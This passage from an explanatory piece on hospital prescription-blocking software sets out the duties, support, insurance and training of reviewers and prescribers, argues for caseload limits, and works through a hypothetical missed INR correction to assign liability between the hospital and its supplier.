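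| **Reviewer** | Check the available facts, decide on time, record a reason and escalate when unsure | Give the reviewer authority to refuse, a manageable caseload and a senior to call; assign no blame for facts the software hid | Written cover for lifting and upholding blocks; proof of separate cover for agency staff | Practice on false blocks, correct blocks and faulty drafts; learn what the rule does not check |
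| **Prescriber** | Decide whether to sign, discuss the risks with the patient and arrange any required tests | State who orders the INR tests, who reads the results and who takes over at the end of a shift | The employer's cover, or a personal policy for an independent doctor | Practice using the emergency release and challenging a block that the reviewer has upheld |

Hospitals are most likely to resist the term that limits caseload, because it costs money every night. Without it, the reviewer may be unable to perform the other duties. If a pharmacist can review 20 cases carefully in a shift and the software sends 60, the hospital has to add staff, improve the rule or send fewer cases for review, because training her to read more carefully won't solve the problem.

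Before using the system, the hospital should test these terms with the supplier, the insurers and the staff involved by working through a hypothetical injury. Suppose the laboratory corrects the woman's INR from 2.8 to 6.1, but the correction never reaches the review screen. The pharmacist lifts the block and the woman bleeds. The hospital should compensate her and explain what happened, then recover the cost from the supplier if the supplier was responsible for the connection to the laboratory. If the supplier and the hospital's IT staff each think the other maintains that connection, they need to settle the question before the system is used for patients.
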